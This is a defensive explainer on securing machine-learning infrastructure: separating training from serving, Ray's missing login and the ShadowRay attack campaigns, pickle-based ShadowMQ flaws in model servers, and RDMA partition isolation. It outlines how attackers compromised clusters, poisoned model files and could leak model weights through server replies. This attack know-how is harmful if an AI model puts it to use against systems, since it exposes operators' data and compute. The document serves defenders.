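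Sharing credentials can undo the separation even between two clusters. A model server only needs to read the model it serves, while a training job needs to read data and write new models. If both use the same storage key, someone who breaks into the model server can download every dataset and replace every model. If the server's key can only read the model it serves, the intruder can use it only to download that model.

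Shared storage also lets an attack travel in the other direction. A malicious library in a training job could write a poisoned pickle file to the folder from which the servers load their models, and each server that loaded it would run the attacker's code. On Vertex AI, Google's machine-learning platform, researchers from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 deployed a single poisoned model and used it to steal all the other fine-tuned models (models a customer has trained further on its own data). It is safer to save finished models in a format such as Safetensors, check them, and then put them in a store that the servers can read but not change.

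Administrator accounts are easy to overlook because they belong to neither workload. If one account manages both clusters, anyone who finds its login file controls both, however well the networks are separated. The owners of some of GitGuardian's 44 clusters apparently left such files in public repositories. An automated deployment tool with administrator rights in both clusters creates the same risk. Using a separate account for each cluster limits a leak to that cluster, provided that neither cluster stores the other's credentials.

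Two clusters cost more to run than one, and GPUs that serve customers by day can't easily switch to training jobs at night. The operator can move whole nodes between the clusters by reinstalling them, but that is too slow for hourly changes in demand. A small team that serves a model only to its own staff may reasonably decide that one cluster is enough. The extra cost is easier to justify once the model server has a public address, particularly if the training data belongs to customers.

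## Ray clusters: the open ports inside a training or serving job

SAP could have put a login on each of its internal services, but many of the frameworks that spread a machine-learning job over several machines had no login option. Their developers left it out because they expected every job to run on a private network. Anyone who can reach such a job over the network may be able to run code in it.

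### Why one job needs so many connections

The GPUs in a large training job often work on different examples and combine their results after every step. If the job spans several nodes, those results cross the network. A model server such as vLLM can also spread one model over several nodes. Some operators run prefill and decode on different nodes, so the intermediate results from prefill must cross the network before decode can begin.

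The processes in a job first have to find one another. In PyTorch, one process usually opens a small shared store where the others post their addresses, and they then connect to each other directly. A fixed list of permitted addresses would soon be out of date, because Kubernetes normally gives a replacement pod a new address.

PyTorch accepts these connections from anywhere, without authentication or encryption. vLLM's *Security* attributes the lack of authentication to performance. Performance is a better reason to omit encryption, which adds work for every byte, than to omit authentication, which a program could do once per connection.

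### Ray and its disputed flaw

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that runs Python programs across a group of machines called a Ray cluster. One member, the head, coordinates the workers. On Kubernetes each member is normally a pod, so one Kubernetes cluster can contain many Ray clusters.

A user can submit any command as a job to the dashboard service on the head node, and Ray runs it. Ray's *Security* page warns that Ray doesn't distinguish a tuning experiment from the installation of malware, and that anyone who can reach the dashboard can run code on the cluster. Cluster members also exchange pickled Python objects, which gives an attacker another way to run code.

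In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray, and Anyscale, Ray's developer, fixed four of them. The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was Ray's lack of a login. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023) gives it a severity of 9.8 out of 10 but marks it as disputed, because Anyscale does not accept that it is a vulnerability. Many security scanners skip disputed entries, so companies with exposed Ray clusters often got no warning.

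### The ShadowRay attacks

In March 2024 Oligo Security's *ShadowRay* reported that attackers had been exploiting Ray's lack of a login for at least seven months. The oldest trace dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw was public. MITRE's *ShadowRay* lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors affected.

The security company found hundreds of compromised clusters and reported thousands of compromised servers. Censys' *Anyscale Ray Dashboard RCE vulnerability via API CVE-2023-48022* (2024) counted only 315 affected hosts on the internet that month. One visible dashboard can belong to a cluster of many machines, which may explain part of the difference.

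Most of the clusters Oligo Security identified were already running cryptocurrency miners or gave attackers a remote command line. The attackers had copied password hashes, which they could try to crack. They also had access to database passwords, SSH keys, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face, Slack and Stripe, though they may not have used them all. In one case, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes was running with administrator rights, so an attacker who entered through Ray could also have taken over the Kubernetes cluster.

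Oligo Security valued the computing power that might have been compromised at almost $1 billion. Reaching that total would take more than 1,100 of AWS's most expensive GPU machines, at $858,480 each per year, so the figure is probably too high.

### The campaign of November 2025

The attacks continued with new attackers and better tools. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) described a campaign that may have begun in September 2024. They counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, compared with a few thousand at the time of the first report. Some of these servers were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers, and they confirmed only some of the others as vulnerable or compromised.

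The attackers first sent many dashboards a harmless job that contacted an internet address they controlled, so they could see which machines were open to attack. A second job listed the members of the Ray cluster and used Ray's scheduler to start malware on each of them. Some compromised clusters then searched for more victims, so the attack spread by itself. A language model probably wrote part of the code, judging by comments left in it.

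The attackers looked especially for A100 GPUs to mine cryptocurrency, and their malware killed rival groups' miners. It claimed about 60% of a cluster's CPUs and GPUs, which left the owner's jobs running and made the theft harder to notice. In one case, the miner had taken 23.9 GB of GPU memory while Ray's dashboard showed the GPU as idle. Operators are more likely to catch this if they measure GPU use on the node itself and compare it with the list of jobs.

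One compromised cluster had over a thousand machines and would have cost more than $3 million a year to rent. A server elsewhere gave access to a 240 GB compressed archive of a company's source code, models and datasets. The attackers also stole database credentials and used some machines to flood other sites with traffic.

GitLab removed the attackers' code on 5 November, and they moved to GitHub within days. GitHub blocked them on 17 November, but they were back with a new account in two hours. By January 2026, established botnet operators were using the same flaw, according to *AI Infrastructure Under Siege* (Toyama, 2026).

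### Whether Ray needed a login

Anyscale argues that Ray exists to run code for whoever can reach it, so its security boundary must lie outside the Ray cluster. In *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023), the company also worried that a login would give users false confidence and lead them to neglect network security, but it promised to add one later. After the first attacks, it released a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet, though it cautioned in *Update on Ray CVE-2023-48022* (2024) that the tool can miss some open ports.

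Lumelsky and Elbaz accept that Ray is safe on a trusted network but reply that many users never read the warning. There was no patch, so those users also had no safer version to install. Oligo Security adds that Ray's own Kubernetes guide encouraged people to make the dashboard listen on every network interface. A login can't replace a private network, but the critics have the better case because both campaigns depended on dashboards that accepted jobs from strangers.

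Attackers could exploit a later flaw, CVE-2025-62593, even when Ray ran on a private network. *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing* (Saglam, 2026) explains how a malicious web page could trick a developer's browser into treating the attacker's site and the developer's computer as one site. The page could then submit a job to a copy of Ray on that computer. A firewall doesn't help, because the request starts inside the trusted network. Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw in November 2025, but attackers were using it against older versions by August 2026, when CISA gave US federal agencies three days to patch (The Next Web, *CISA orders a three-day patch*).

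Ray 2.52 also introduced the promised login, but users had to switch it on. Saglam's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025) called it a step towards making Ray secure by default. VulnCheck's *Anyscale Ray Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration* lists the disabled login as a vulnerability with its own CVE number and a severity of 9.3. Version 2.59 turned the login on by default for clusters that a program starts on its own machine. According to Ray's documentation, operators of remote clusters still had to enable it themselves in mid-November 2026, and version 2.61 is the one that extends the default to all clusters.

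Every member and user of a Ray cluster logs in with the same token. The token never expires, and Ray sends it unencrypted unless the administrator adds encryption. On Kubernetes, the KubeRay operator, which creates and manages Ray clusters, can generate the token and store it as a Secret. From version 2.55, Ray can instead check users against Kubernetes access rules, so they don't have to share a token.

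None of this separates jobs inside one Ray cluster. Tenants who do not trust each other need separate Ray clusters, with network rules between them. According to Red Hat's *Implementing best practices*, OpenShift AI 3.0 automatically applies network isolation to every new Ray cluster.

### ShadowMQ: one mistake in many model servers

Ray runs submitted code by design, but several model servers did so by mistake. In November 2025 Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traced the mistake to code that developers had copied between projects. The code received messages through ZeroMQ, a library for passing data between programs, and turned them into Python objects with pickle. The connections had no login, and a malicious message could run code when the receiver loaded it, as a poisoned model file can.

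The company first found the pattern in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code elsewhere. The vulnerable file in SGLang, a widely used model server, began with a note that its developers had adapted it from vLLM.

| Software | CVE | Developers' response |
|---|---|---|
| Meta Llama Stack | CVE-2024-50050 | Replaced pickle with JSON, a format that holds only data |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | Left the flaw in the old V0 engine; the V1 engine does not have it |
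| NVIDIA TensorRT-LLM | CVE-2025-23254 | Added a check that the sender knows a secret key |
| Modular Max Server | CVE-2025-60455 | Replaced pickle with another data format |
| SGLang | – | Incomplete fixes as of November 2025 |
| Microsoft Sarathi-Serve | – | No fix as of November 2025 |

Oligo Security describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017* records that the developers decided not to repair the V0 engine, which had been off by default since version 0.8.0. The flaw affected only models spread over several machines, where the secondary machines connect to the primary and load what it sends. An attacker would therefore have to take over the primary or impersonate it.

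The researchers found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the internet, some of which clearly belonged to production model servers. They did not report how many ran vulnerable code.

### What vLLM tells operators to do

The vLLM project describes all traffic between vLLM nodes as insecure by default and tells operators to put the nodes on an isolated network. Replacing pickle does not make this traffic safe. A firewall should admit outside connections only to the port where the server accepts requests, and only the job's own machines should be able to reach the internal ports.

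Setting a private address for vLLM helps but is not enough, because the shared store that PyTorch opens listens on every network interface by default, even when vLLM runs on a single machine. In the vLLM service described in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, the operator could specify a private address, but PyTorch still listened on every interface, and an attacker who reached the service could run code on the server.

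In Kubernetes, an operator can follow the advice with a NetworkPolicy that lets the pods of one model server reach only each other on the internal ports. The policy restricts ordinary network traffic but not RDMA.

### Separating tenants on the training network

With RDMA, a program registers part of its memory with the network card, and a card on another machine can then read or write that memory directly. The cards can often reach GPU memory too, which avoids copying the data through main memory. The host kernel helps set up the connection but does not handle the data. Network plugins enforce most NetworkPolicy rules in the host kernel, so those rules don't apply to RDMA data.

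A remote network card must present a key to access memory. The key crosses the network unencrypted, so it protects against mistakes better than against an attacker who can capture the traffic. The network cards and switches have to provide reliable separation.

On InfiniBand, a type of network common in large GPU clusters, a central program called the subnet manager gives each network card a list of partition keys. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving card drops packets whose key is not on its list. A key contains a 15-bit partition number and one bit that marks full or limited membership. Full members can reach everyone in the partition, while limited members can reach only full members. An operator can therefore make a storage server a full member and the tenants limited members, so that the tenants can all use the storage but cannot contact each other.

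Switches can check the keys too, which is worth enabling in case an attacker takes over a node and its card. The operator also has to stop ordinary nodes from sending management commands as if they were the subnet manager, because an attacker who could do that might rewrite the partitions.

Ethernet networks that carry RDMA use virtual networks for the same purpose. The card or switch marks each packet with a network number, and the switches deliver the packet only within that network. The operator must set the number outside the pod, because a tenant who could choose the number could join another tenant's network.

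Pods that use RDMA often get a second network interface through an add-on such as Multus, and a standard NetworkPolicy covers only the first interface. An extension called MultiNetworkPolicy can cover the others, but it usually relies on the kernel too, so it can't filter RDMA traffic.

Some operators avoid the extra interface by letting training pods use the node's own network. Such a pod has the node's address and can use all its interfaces. Most network plugins can't distinguish its traffic from the node's, so rules that select pods by label don't affect it. Kubernetes also always permits traffic between a node and the pods running on it, so a pod with host networking may be able to reach every pod on the same node despite their policies. Admission rules should deny this setting to tenants, as Kubernetes' standard Baseline and Restricted security profiles do.

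### A plan for one cluster

Suppose a company has one Kubernetes cluster with a training area, a serving area, and a store for finished models. Each has its own namespace, and training and serving pods run on separate nodes. The operator first blocks all incoming and outgoing connections for every pod in the three namespaces, then permits only these:

| From | To | Purpose | Further limit |
|---|---|---|---|
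| Ingress controller | Model server's request port | Users' requests | User login and rate limit |
| Model-server pods | Pods of the same model server | Traffic between nodes | Own RDMA partition, if used |
| Model-server pods | Model store | Load a model | Key that can only read that model |
| Job gateway | Head of a Ray cluster | Submit training jobs | User login at the gateway, then Ray token |
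| KubeRay operator | Head of a Ray cluster | Manage jobs | Ray token |
| Training pods | Pods of the same Ray cluster | Ray and PyTorch traffic | Own RDMA partition |
| Training pods | Training storage | Read data, save checkpoints | Key for one project |
| Release job | Training storage | Fetch a finished model | Read-only key |
| Release job | Model store | Publish a checked model | The only key that can write |
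| All pods | Cluster's name service | Find other services | Internal names only |

Each row with both ends inside the cluster needs two rules, one that lets the sender connect and one that lets the receiver accept the connection. Replies on a permitted connection pass automatically. A NetworkPolicy can't enforce the limits in the last column. For example, who can change a model depends on the storage keys.

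Operators can easily forget to limit DNS lookups. In the first ShadowRay attacks, compromised machines reported to the attackers by looking up an internet domain name. A pod that can look up outside names can leak small amounts of data the same way, even if the operator has blocked every other outgoing connection.

No row in the table allows traffic from serving to training, or any traffic to the internet, the API server or the cloud's metadata service. A Ray cluster that adds workers automatically needs one more exception so that its head can reach the API server, with an account that can change only that cluster's pods.

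### What a compromised model server can still reach

An attacker who gains control of one model-server pod also gets the model's weights and every prompt that passes through the pod. If the model runs on several nodes, its internal connections don't require a login, so the operator should assume the attacker can take over the other pods of that model server.

The pod can't open a connection to the internet, but the attacker can still extract data by sending requests to the model server. The malicious code puts pieces of the weights into the server's replies, which pass through the ingress controller like ordinary replies. If the controller allows one user 1 MB per second, stealing a 100 GB model takes about 28 hours. Limiting the size and rate of replies would slow this down, and alerting on unusually large ones could reveal it.

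With the pod's read-only key, an attacker can read from the model store only what is already in the pod's memory. The attacker can't reach the training area, and the Ray token is a second barrier if someone later weakens the network rules by mistake.

This changes if the attacker escapes onto the node, for instance through the GPU driver, and takes control of its other pods and network rules. The training pods are on other nodes, whose own rules still block incoming connections, but the attacker can now reach the API server with the node's credentials. If the node's network card can also join the training jobs' RDMA partition, the attacker may be able to bypass NetworkPolicy and contact training machines. The switches should therefore keep serving nodes out of that partition.

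### What changes with two clusters

If the company moves serving to its own Kubernetes cluster, the first stage of the attack stays the same. After an escape, however, the node's credentials work only with the serving cluster's API server. Even an attacker who becomes administrator there can't read the training cluster's Secrets, start pods on its nodes or change its network policies.

Two clusters can still share a network, however. If their pods can reach each other's addresses, the company needs a firewall between them, because a NetworkPolicy in one cluster can't select pods in the other by label. Similarly, if both clusters use the same InfiniBand switches for RDMA, one subnet manager normally controls the partitions for both, and a mistake in those partitions can let the clusters reach each other over InfiniBand.

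The model store also needs to move to a storage service outside both clusters, with its own accounts. If it stayed in the training cluster, the firewall would need an opening from the public side to the private one. If it moved to the serving cluster, an attacker with administrator rights there could replace the models. The release job and the model servers would use the new store with the same limits as before.
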